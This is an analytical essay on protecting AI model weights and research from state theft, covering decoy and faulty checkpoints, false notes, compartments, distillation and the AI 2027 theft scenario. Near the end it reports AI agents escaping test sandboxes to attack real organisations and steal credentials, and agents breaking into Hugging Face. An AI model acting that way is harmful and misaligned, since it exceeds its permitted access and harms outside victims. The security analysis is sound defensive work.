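The developer could try to slow the rival down by letting it steal a checkpoint with a hidden fault, much as the CIA did with computer chips. But the rival can test stolen weights quickly, so it would probably find any fault large enough to matter in everyday use within days. A fault too small to notice would hardly affect its progress.

A fault that appears only in rare circumstances, such as when the model writes a certain kind of military software, is harder to find, but the rival may never trigger it, or may accidentally remove it through further training. If the rival finds and repairs the fault, it has a working model, just as Iran might have had a working design if its scientists had corrected the blueprints.

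The fault could also reach the developer's own customers if an engineer mistook the faulty checkpoint for the genuine one. Some employees would have to know which copy was which, and a rival that recruited one of them could avoid the fake. Even if only the rival used the faulty checkpoint, the fault might harm people who relied on the model and had nothing to do with the theft.

A worthless file of the same size avoids most of these problems. Suppose a developer stores three such files beside the genuine weights, and a thief cannot tell the four apart without copying them. A thief with time for one copy has a 25% chance of taking the right file. An intruder with lasting access can keep trying and needs 2.5 copies on average. At one megabyte a second, that takes about 30 days for the 1.05-terabyte model, instead of 12 days without the worthless files.

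Fake model files may protect better against one-off theft than against lasting access, as long as the developer puts them in place before the theft. They help much less if the thief can first run the files on the developer's machines or see which one the staff use.

### False research notes

False research notes are harder to check because the rival has to run an experiment. If it fails, the rival's researchers may blame their own mistakes and try again. A small training run would expose many invented methods, but not one said to work only on large models.

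The best decoy might be notes on a real method that the developer tried and abandoned, with the disappointing final result left out. The notes would match the staff's emails from the time, and the developer would lose little if the rival recognised the method as a dead end, though the rival might still see a way to make it work. Notes that mix real advances with invented ones are more likely to help the rival.

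The developer's own researchers may also read the false notes planted for an intruder, and one of them could waste a month on a method that does not work. The security team could put the notes only where it has seen the intruder looking, such as a compromised mailbox. But an intruder who reads the rest of the company's email might notice that nobody mentions the project the notes describe.

An intruder who copies thousands of documents in one visit may never read the false ones the developer has planted. An intruder who keeps coming back with new searches is easier to mislead, because the developer can see what they want to know and plant a false answer.

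### What doubt does to the rival's lag

False material can slow a rival down even if the rival never uses it, because a rival that suspects some of its stolen material is false has to check all of it before use. Reed claimed that the Soviets eventually came to suspect this and had "no way of knowing which equipment was sound". But Weiss wrote that they never detected the operation, in which case it gave them no reason for doubt. Another KGB veteran told The Moscow Times that the agency thoroughly checked its secret purchases anyway.

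The table shows how extra checking would affect the rival in the lag model's main example, where the rival otherwise needs a month to put each copy into service.

| Extra time spent checking each copy | Average lag over 24 months: copying every three months | Average lag over 24 months: one theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 months | 5.5 months |
| 1 month | 2.75 months | 6.0 months |
| 3 months | 4.75 months | 6.6 months |

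Each month of checking adds a full month to the average lag of a rival that keeps copying. The first month adds only half a month to the average lag of a one-off thief, whose advantage would have run out after a year anyway.

A developer probably cannot make a rival spend months checking stolen weights. Standard tests take days, and the rival could use the model for unimportant work while it looked for hidden faults. Doubts about stolen research secrets should delay the rival longer, because each check may need a training run. On the trend described earlier, a rival that took four months instead of two to apply each stolen method would need about 1.4 times the leader's computing power to match the leader, rather than 1.2 times.

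The developer might create some doubt by announcing that it alters checkpoints, whether or not it does. The testers in Ferguson-Walter's third exercise wasted time looking for decoys that did not exist. But they had only a day, and a state that had stolen several checkpoints and found nothing wrong with them would probably stop worrying. The announcement might also make the developer's customers worry about hidden faults in the models they were paying for.

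## Limiting what an undetected intruder can collect

A developer can watch or mislead an intruder only after finding it, and by then a state's hackers may have been inside the network for months. How much they collect in that time depends largely on what each stolen account can access.

### Assuming that someone is already inside

Companies traditionally protected their networks at the edge and trusted anyone who had logged in from the office or over a secure connection. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, point out that an attacker who gets past such a boundary can move from system to system unhindered. Their guide for NIST, the American standards agency, defines the alternative, zero trust, in which a company assumes that an attacker is already present and trusts nobody just for being on its network or using one of its laptops.

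Under zero trust, the company checks the person and the device before it opens a connection to any file store or program, and it keeps checking afterwards. It gives each person and each program only the access they need. It also divides its systems so that someone who takes over one cannot easily reach the next.

Suppose a hacker steals the password of an engineer who prepares training data. On an old-style network, the password may get the hacker inside, where they can try every server. Under zero trust, the hacker's first request fails because it comes from an unknown laptop. If the hacker has taken over the engineer's laptop, requests for training data succeed, but a request for the weights fails.

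These checks cannot detect a thief whose requests are permitted. Rose and colleagues' list of threats to a zero-trust system includes stolen passwords, insiders, and tampering with the component that decides who gets access. The SolarWinds hackers did something similar when they forged electronic passes. Moving to zero trust also takes years. Most organisations will run a mixture of old and new systems in the meantime, and an intruder would look for the old ones.

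### Weights, code, notes and chat

For an AI developer, least access is easiest to apply to model weights, because most researchers need to use a model but not copy it. They can send it questions while only a few programs read the weights file.

Training code is harder to divide because its parts depend on each other. An engineer working on one part may need to run the whole program. The developer can supply the other parts in a form that a computer can run but people cannot easily read, though the engineer will then struggle to diagnose faults in them.

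The developer can divide research notes by project and remove people's access when they change teams. A plan for the next large training run is harder to divide because it draws on many teams' results. It is also worth more to a thief than any single team's notes, so only a few people should be able to read it.

Staff use chat to discuss failed experiments and share code, and sometimes passwords. If a channel is open to the whole company, an intruder with access to one account can read years of messages. Deleting old messages would limit the loss, but new employees could no longer learn from them.

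Internal AI assistants can undo these divisions. An assistant that answers questions about the company's work has to search the company's code, notes and chat. If it searches from its own account with access to everything, anyone who can question it can get at everything. It is safer for the assistant to search only what the person asking is allowed to open.

An AI assistant saves a thief a lot of reading. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's meetings, used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing described in a Reuters report (carried by NDTV, November 2026).

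An AI agent that works unattended needs narrow permissions too, since a hacker who takes it over can do whatever the agent could. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked better permission systems for agents as the third most important of the areas they considered.

### How much one account exposes

Suppose that a developer spreads its secrets evenly over 20 compartments, and that each account opens k of them, chosen at random. An intruder who controls m accounts can then read, on average:

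share of secrets exposed = 1 − (1 − k/20)^m

| Compartments each account opens | 1 stolen account | 3 stolen accounts | 10 stolen accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 10 | 50% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Tight compartments help most against an intruder with one account. If each account opens one compartment instead of four, a single stolen account exposes a quarter as much as it otherwise would, but ten stolen accounts still expose almost half as much. An intruder who adds an account every month would have ten in less than a year, so the developer still has to look for intruders.

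The formula also treats all accounts alike, although a few administrators may be able to open every compartment. If 995 of 1,000 accounts can open one compartment each and the other five can open all of them, the average looks excellent, but a capable intruder will target those five.

### OpenAI's shared code

Reuters' reporting suggests that OpenAI, a leading developer, was far from this ideal. Five people familiar with its practices said that it stored most of its code in a single repository. Anybody with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack, a workplace chat service, and on GitHub. The density of the code repository may have deterred some attackers in the past, but AI agents can now search it for them.

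OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain all of its code, its model weights or other critical details of its models. OpenAI and one of the five people also said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work. The employees' and OpenAI's descriptions may both be accurate, since the employees were partly describing the past and "much of" allows for exceptions. Neither includes enough figures to work out how much a single user account exposes today.

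In 2023, an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If so, the hacker could have taken the same details through any employee's account. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, shared a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with some board members that year.

In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and got into some internal systems, including the shared repository. They started with a malicious image on OpenAI's public forum for developers, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). The break-in took less than 72 hours and cost less than $3,000 in AI usage, a budget that fits the second-weakest class of attacker on RAND's scale. OpenAI paid them $6,500 for reporting it.

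OpenAI has changed its security a good deal since then. In August, the executive in charge of securing its internal systems moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. SecurityWeek reports that the company also redrew its network boundaries so that taking over one running program does not by itself give access to the internet or the company's internal networks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* describes how OpenAI uses AI models to look for excessive permissions and unintended connections between systems.

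OpenAI made some of these changes to contain its own AI agents after they attacked Hugging Face, but they would also restrict a human intruder. They do less to limit employees whose permissions let them read too much.

### The break-in at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up only months old, got into Anthropic's Slack while looking for flaws under a programme in which Anthropic pays people to report them. Its researchers tried for several days without success. Their AI agents then found a way in through other companies' ordinary business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Some of the messages were about Anthropic's most advanced models, Infobae reports.

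Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had not reached its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day. It then kept the affected services offline until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, according to Inc. Russia.

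The two companies disagree about how serious the break-in was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security risk and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Cathedral sells AI security to the American government and has an interest in alarming reports, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, examined the findings for *The Washington Post*. He thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

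Anthropic seems to have guarded its weights better than its conversations. However, if Cathedral did hold back, the break-in did not fully test the barriers around the weights. According to Lebanon24, a former OpenAI researcher told Vox that such conversations can reveal how a company trains its models even if the hackers never get the weights. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #192*, called this break-in the scariest of the recent ones because both OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work through Slack.

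Anthropic's quick response would have prevented lasting access if the company would also have noticed a quieter intruder. Agents that search a network as fast as they can are easier to spot than a spy who reads one channel a week through an employee's account.

### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project divided its work strictly because General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. Tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium for the bomb, and most of them learned what their work was for only when the United States bombed Hiroshima. A foreign agent who recruited one of them would have learned little about how the weapon worked.

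Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, was more open. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, believed researchers had to be able to discuss each other's problems, and he held regular meetings for the scientific staff. Klaus Fuchs worked in the theoretical division and could describe the whole plutonium bomb to his Soviet contacts. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. David Greenglass, a machinist, could supply only rough sketches and descriptions of the parts he had come across. Fuchs understood far more physics than Greenglass, but he also had access to much more of the work.

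Strict compartments did not keep spies out of the rest of the Manhattan Project. The US Army drafted George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence agent, and assigned him to Oak Ridge and later to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio. His job monitoring radiation gave him a reason to visit many buildings. At an AI developer, system administrators and the engineers who keep the computers running have similarly broad access. A rival may prefer to recruit one of them rather than a famous researcher, so even junior staff in these jobs need close checks.

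### What secrecy costs

Physicist Richard Feynman later described how secrecy slowed some of the calculations at Los Alamos. A group of young technicians ran them on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they finished nine in three months and invented better ways of working. Their rate rose ninefold, though this is one man's recollection, and practice and new management must also have contributed.

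Secrecy also created a danger at Oak Ridge, according to Feynman. Workers there did not know that a much smaller amount of uranium can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water, so they might have stored too much of it together. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it hid a model's training methods from the staff who test the model's safety.

Researchers who cannot read the notes of a team in another compartment may also spend weeks of expensive computing time retesting a method which that team has already shown does not work on large models. Some researchers might leave for a more open company. According to NDTV, both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because they think it leads to breakthroughs.

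Few researchers have measured these drawbacks inside companies, but economists have studied the effects of secrecy and restricted access between organisations. Daniel Gross examined about 11,000 American patent applications that the government kept secret during the Second World War. The secrecy orders kept the inventions out of public view, but they also reduced later invention that built on them. Heidi Williams studied human genes that the company Celera had sequenced first and whose data it sold under restrictions for up to two years. She found that these genes led to about 20% to 30% less later research and product development than comparable genes whose data was free.

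Neither study measures how compartments affect colleagues in the same company. A manager can tell two teams to share a result when it matters, which Celera's customers could not do. But a young field in which ideas pass quickly between teams might lose more than 30%. It therefore makes sense to consider a range of slowdowns.

### When a slower leader still gains

In an earlier example, reading the developer's research raised a rival's own pace from 50% to 80% of the developer's. Suppose that compartments slow the developer by a fraction s and the rival's pace falls back to r, with both measured against the developer's original pace. The developer's lead then grows by 1 − s − r months each month, compared with 0.2 months if the rival can read everything. (This covers the months after the last model theft, before the lag reaches its usual limit.) The developer gains if:

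s < 0.8 − r

If compartments keep the rival from learning anything useful, r is 0.5 and a slowdown of up to 30% is worthwhile. If they block only half of the rival's benefit, r is 0.65 and the limit falls to 15%. A slowdown as large as the effect in Williams's study would then do more harm than good.

The developer bears this burden whether or not there is an intruder. If it thinks the chance that someone is reading its research is one in three, the limits fall to 10% and 5%. A large developer of interest to several states probably has a compromised employee somewhere, but that person may not work on anything important.

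Compartments also gain little against a rival that could not use the stolen research. If a chip shortage means that reading everything raises r only from 0.5 to 0.55, even perfect secrecy justifies a slowdown of at most 5%. A developer can reduce the slowdown by restricting only the few methods that would help a rival most and leaving the rest open to its staff.

A developer that compartments slow down by 10% loses 1.2 months a year to competitors that steal nothing, so a three-month lead over the next company would be gone in two and a half years. A rival state could then switch to stealing from the new leader. Compartments therefore protect a country's lead much better if all its top developers have them.

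A company acting alone has a strong reason not to adopt these limits, because they would slow its work. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". David Robinson, who oversaw transparency work in OpenAI's safety team until September, told Vox that time pressure had made it hard for the company to be careful enough. *AI Security Priorities* argues for public investment in security measures that no single company could justify commercially. That investment could pay for the technology, but it would not make up for the months a company lost.

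### Why compartments do less against a single theft

Compartments restrict an intruder who wants every new model more than they restrict a thief who wants just one, because the thief has to reach the right compartment only once. If the thief recruits one of the few people who look after the weights, it does not matter how well the developer guards everything else.

An intruder who wants a steady supply of models has to get in again each time the developer puts a new model in a new compartment with new keys and a new list of users. Suppose the developer does this for each of the four models it finishes in a year, and the intruder has the same independent chance of getting into each compartment. The table shows the results, using the lag model's main example for the long-run average lag.

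| Chance of entering each compartment | Steals at least one of four models | Steals all four | Rival's long-run average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.75 months |
| 90% | Over 99% | 66% | 1.9 months |
| 50% | 94% | 6% | 3.1 months |
| 20% | 59% | 0.2% | 5.0 months |

An intruder that fails half the time will still almost certainly steal at least one model within the year. But it will probably miss some models, and the rival's average lag rises by more than a month. If only 20% of its attempts succeed, the intruder will still more likely than not steal at least one model, but the rival loses most of the benefit of persistent access.

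The chances are unlikely to be independent in practice. An intruder who entered one compartment through a flaw in the storage software can probably enter the next one the same way, unless the developer has fixed the flaw. If the same ten people look after every model, an intruder who has recruited one of them does not have to start again. The developer could give each model to a different team, but it would lose some of the previous team's experience.

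## What threat assessments and forecasts say about AI developers

Compartments, limits on outbound data and separate storage for model weights protect only the developers that have them. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on RAND's five-level scale.

### Vulnerability and compromise

The Financial Times described Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems as highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Level three security is enough against criminal groups and insiders but not against leading intelligence agencies, and a company just below that level cannot count on stopping insiders either.

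EconoTimes does not name the reviewers or describe their methods. It notes that the level applies to each company, not to its models. A single level can hide large differences within a company, which may guard its weights far more closely than its staff's messages, as Anthropic seems to have done.

The grade is close to what Dean forecast in April 2025. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at level two for weight security at the end of 2024 and expected the leading American company to reach level three in 2026. A developer meets a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its weights in under two months. A theft that took three months would not count against the developer, so a good grade is little evidence that it can stop slower attackers.

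Companies also set their own security standards and can change them. About a week before Anthropic announced its "preliminary" egress controls in May 2025, it narrowed the standard it was about to adopt by excluding theft by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, was less sure, because outsiders do not know what share of the staff could get such access.

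Weak defences do not show that anyone has broken in, and the known compromises are milder. According to The Week's *AI arms race*, Anthropic confirmed in 2026 that it was investigating how a group of users had got into Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected partners. The users could apparently query the model, but nobody has reported that they took its weights. They would lose access as soon as the company closed the gap, as would anyone who used xAI's leaked key.

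At the end of September 2026, Congressman Ro Khanna sent letters asking the companies for data on known attempts to reach their weights and how they defend against such theft, Alper reports. Even complete answers would leave out any attempts the companies had not noticed. Khanna wrote that China could wipe out the American lead in AI "with one click" by stealing an advanced model, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. One stolen copy may be enough for such a group to pose that danger, but it probably would not be enough for China to erase the American lead. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment.

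The lack of a confirmed theft is more reassuring if such thefts usually become public. Suppose the chance that a state's hackers are inside a particular developer's network is 50%. If the public would have heard about it in only one case out of five, hearing nothing lowers that chance to 44%. If the public would have heard in four cases out of five, the chance falls to 17%. Given what RAND's experts said about unreported state attacks, the first case is probably more realistic.

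### What American intelligence agencies say in public

The agencies most likely to know about such break-ins have published little about them. ODNI (2026), which oversees American intelligence, consulted all of the agencies for its March Annual Threat Assessment. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the assessment calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the "most capable competitor" to the United States.

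Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told the House intelligence committee that China aims to replace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030 (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). She expected China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups to keep trying to break into private companies' networks as well as the government's, to collect intelligence, prepare for later disruption and make money.

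The first two aims usually require an intruder to stay in the network, so the agencies' general description of state hacking fits lasting access better than a single theft. But Gabbard was describing attacks on every kind of network, and her statement does not mention the theft of AI models. It also omits Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, although the agencies have spent years dealing with both.

The National Interest (2026) gave the written assessment a strong grade for its analysis of cyber threats but criticized it for hedging on specific ongoing operations. The agencies may not have known of any theft from an AI developer, or they may have known of one and kept quiet, perhaps to avoid alerting an intruder they were watching.

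### The single theft in AI 2027

The best-known prediction of a theft is much more specific and comes from outside government. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, which trails by about six months in mid-2026. Its five authors, who include Dean and a former OpenAI researcher, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

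The scenario AI 2027 describes Chinese spies who have been inside OpenBrain, a fictional AI developer, for years before China steals a model. They regularly pass on research secrets and occasionally steal code. The model's weights are harder to get. China's hackers think they can take them with the spies' help, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security.

China's leaders therefore have to choose when to use their one chance to steal a model. Stealing Agent-1 in mid-2026 would speed up their research by nearly 50%, but if they wait for a better model, OpenBrain may cut off their access first. They wait, and the next model, Agent-2, triples the pace of research into better methods.

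A rough calculation supports waiting to steal Agent-2. By early 2027 a rival six months behind would probably have a model like the early Agent-1, so stealing Agent-2 would raise its pace from 1.5 times normal to three times, a gain of 1.5, compared with 0.5 from stealing Agent-1 earlier. If either gain lasted equally long, waiting would be better as long as the later theft had more than a one-in-three chance of success. Spies improve those odds because they can report when a better model is ready and whether the company is about to strengthen its defences.

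In the scenario "AI 2027", China steals the AI model Agent-2 in less than two hours in February 2027. The hackers use an insider's administrator account to get into about 25 servers that run the model, extract the keys that protect the weights in memory, and copy about 4% of the weights from each server. An AI agent that monitors traffic detects the unusual transfer, but the weights still reach China.

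The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres. According to a note to the scenario, the next model, Agent-3, is about ten terabytes, and stealing it in the same way would now take more than three months. American intelligence agencies are confident that they would at least notice China preparing for a larger operation.

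One of the authors later wrote in an online discussion that it had been "a toss up" whether China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4. The author remembered two main reasons for stopping at one theft. First, OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft much harder and, in particular, slower to prepare. Second, China was only two to three months behind during 2027, so a second theft would have gained it too little to justify the extra effort.

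These reasons depend on each other. If copying the model out of the developer's network takes more than three months, a rival that trails by two or three months will already have a better model of its own when the copy arrives, so the copy will be almost useless to it. If the copying took a week, the rival could still gain from it.

Ryan Greenblatt, who commented on the scenario before its release, disagrees about the egress limit. He guesses that China would probably have stolen full weights again. He has become less confident in such limits because developers have moved towards smaller models that learn more of their skills through reinforcement learning, and because thieves may be able to compress a model further than he had thought. If the sixteenfold compression that Brown and colleagues claim worked on Agent-3, three months would shrink to about six days.

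Greenblatt also thought that China would have stolen the results of this later training, and that it might do so by reproducing them in a different model without taking the whole file. He still considered a single theft plausible, though less likely. He counted only three main models before OpenBrain's security becomes good in December 2027, so two thefts would capture most of them. When progress is this fast, there is time for only a few operations that take months.

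The dispute is about weights, which China steals only once in *AI 2027*. Research secrets leak almost throughout the scenario, so it is a forecast of lasting access. After the theft, the government requires security clearances and OpenBrain removes some staff, but one spy, who is not a Chinese citizen, keeps sending secrets to Beijing. Investigators catch the last spy in August 2027 by wiretapping employees. By then China has learned how OpenBrain designed Agent-3 and what it plans for Agent-4.

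The leaked secrets appear to help DeepCent. In August it is two months behind OpenBrain and working at half the pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. In the simple model of the lag, six months after a single theft, a rival working at half the leader's pace would be about four months behind. The leaked secrets could explain part of the difference, and OpenBrain's accelerating progress probably explains much of the rest, since the same gap in capability then amounts to fewer months. Russia's spies also steal secrets from American companies, but Russia has no major AI project that could use them.

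AI 2027 says progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in its story. At a fifth of the speed, the two or three months of lag might become a year or more. A second theft would then no longer be pointless even if the transfer took three months, and China would have more time to prepare it. The case for a single theft is therefore strongest if progress is very fast.

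Developers may also choose to slow down. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has put off its next large training run until at least January 2027. A stolen copy keeps its value until the developer makes a better model, and in the meantime an intruder who stays in the network has no newer model to take. Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before its staff can use a newly trained model for research. An intruder who copied the weights on the first day could spend those two weeks setting the model up.

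Dean also polled security professionals at workshops on AI security. Their strong consensus was that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, and they mostly expected that a company would need government help to reach level five. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most. The question was also only whether a theft would happen, so a single copy and a five-year presence would both count as a yes.

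### Imitation without a break-in

A rival can also learn from a leading developer's models without entering that developer's network, by training its own model on their answers (distillation). The NSA, the FBI and CISA warned about distillation in September 2026. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. They also found that American firms help supply the data that Chinese developers train on.

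Distillation is also a normal way to build a model. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reports that the two committees acknowledged this when they announced their investigation, and that they objected to fake accounts, networks that hide a customer's location, and other ways around a company's rules.

DeepSeek, one of the accused companies, has denied copying OpenAI deliberately. It said in a 2025 paper in *Nature* that some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included them on purpose. That explanation covers an older model, not the models involved in the 2026 accusations.

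For a rival, distillation works much like persistent access, because each new model the developer sells supplies new material. But the rival gets only the models' answers. It learns nothing from models the developer keeps internal, and little from one like Mythos Preview, which few customers could use.

The seven-month lag in the main example already reflects what Chinese developers gain from distillation, so theft would add less. The table shows how much each kind of theft would shorten the rival's average lag over two years under different assumptions. As before, the rival needs a month to put a copy into service, and repeated copying means a new copy every three months.

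| Assumption | Lag without theft | Rival's own pace (r) | Gain from one theft | Gain from repeated copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation works better than now | 4 months | 0.5 | 0.4 months | 2.25 months |
| Main example | 7 months | 0.5 | 1.5 months | 5.25 months |
| Developers block distillation | 9 months | 0.5 | 2.7 months | 7.25 months |
| Developers block it, and the rival also slows down | 9 months | 0.3 | 1.9 months | 6.95 months |

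A developer that blocks imitation gives its rival more reason to break in. The last row is probably more realistic than the third, because a rival that can no longer imitate the leader would also improve a stolen model more slowly. A single stolen copy would then go out of date sooner, while repeated copying would keep almost all its value.

It is hard to block distillation completely without also turning away customers. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that on 11 June 2026 Anthropic apologised for silently limiting the answers its new model Fable 5 gave to users the company suspected of trying to replicate its technology. Two days later the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 on security grounds. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models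 for everyone.

### AI on both sides of a break-in

How long intruders can stay in a developer's networks will depend partly on AI, which helps both attackers and defenders. *Act now* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away.

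Some general models could already carry out break-ins by themselves. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reports that Anthropic ran 141,006 security tests in which Claude was supposed to have no internet access. In a handful of them, an error let Claude reach the internet and attack real organisations, and it took login details and a database from one. Some of these break-ins happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it checked its records after a similar disclosure by OpenAI.

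Anthropic did not notice those attacks for about three months, although nobody was trying to hide them. The median espionage case of 2025 went undetected for not much longer. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Gallagher and colleagues, "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them." He thought nobody knew how common such attacks were.

OpenAI's agents were much easier to notice. They took only hours to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. METR, a research group that investigated, found that about 700 agents took part. Using many agents may get an intruder into a network quickly, but one who wants to stay would probably use far fewer.

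Hugging Face also used AI to investigate. CBS News reports that it first tried leading American models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so it switched to freely downloadable models. According to Gallagher and colleagues, it relied on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An AI developer would not have this problem, since it can remove the safeguards from its own models for its security team.

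Homeland Security News Wire argues that AI could favour defenders overall if enough of them have it, because they can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The *New York Times*, quoted in The Week, reports that experts disagree about whether either side has gained a significant advantage. Gabbard expected both sides to become faster.

Faster attack and faster defence affect different stages of a theft, so they would not cancel out. Better monitoring most hurts an intruder who stays. If AI tripled the daily chance of detection from its level in the 2025 espionage cases, the median stay would fall from 122 days to about 41, and the chance of lasting three months, long enough to take a second copy, would fall from 60% to 22%. A thief who needed only one day inside would still have a 98% chance of avoiding detection, not counting the added risk of being detected when moving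 the file.

AI makes it easier to break in again. A rival could steal a model, lose its access within weeks and send its agents back for the next one. If this worked every three months, its average lag would be 1.75 months, the same as for an intruder who never left. Investigators would see several short break-ins and might conclude that long stays had become rare, even though the rival was still getting every new model. However, the rival could not read research notes between break-ins, and the developer would find another flaw to fix each time it discovered one.

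Unlike most victims, an AI developer can also guard its network with its newest model while the rival attacks with an older one. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, expected China to have a model comparable to Mythos by early 2027, about a year after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos. A rival that stole the newest model could remove this advantage for a while. It could then use the stolen model to steal the next one, unless the developer finished a better model before the rival had the stolen one working.

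### Who is in a position to know

The assessments and forecasts differ in how their authors worked, what they wanted and what they could see.

| Source | Basis | Possible bias | Access to secret information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security reviews reported by the *Financial Times* | Grades on RAND's scale | Hard to judge without knowing who ordered them | Probably the companies' internal information |
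| Gabbard | Judgements of the intelligence agencies | Agencies protect their sources, and the administration sets their priorities | Extensive, but mostly unpublished |
| House Homeland Security Committee | Hearings and briefings by agencies and companies | Its chairman wants tougher measures against China | Classified briefings and a secret annex |
| Alper, on Khanna's letters | Questions to five companies | Khanna wants stronger oversight; the companies want to protect their reputations | Depends on the replies |
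| *AI 2027* and Dean | Trends, exercises and workshop polls | The authors want to draw attention to fast AI progress | No sign of classified information |

The reviews are the best evidence on vulnerability because they concern actual companies, but they cannot show how long an intruder would stay or whether one is already inside. The House report has stronger evidence on distillation than on theft. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House report drew on classified briefings as well as public hearings, but the House report's main subject is American companies' use of Chinese models. Readers without access to the secret annex cannot check how much of the evidence comes from American developers, which compete with the firms they accuse.

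Only the forecasters say how many times a rival would steal a model. They are less independent of each other than they look, because Dean helped write *AI 2027* and Greenblatt commented on it before publication. Their shared view that secrets are harder to protect than weights is better supported, because secrets are much smaller. Their answers on whether China would return for a second model are much closer to guesses, as the "toss up" remark indicates.

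Khanna's questions could produce better evidence if the companies give dates as well as totals. Several attempts to steal one company's weights, each soon after it finished a new model, would suggest that someone inside was telling the thieves when to try.
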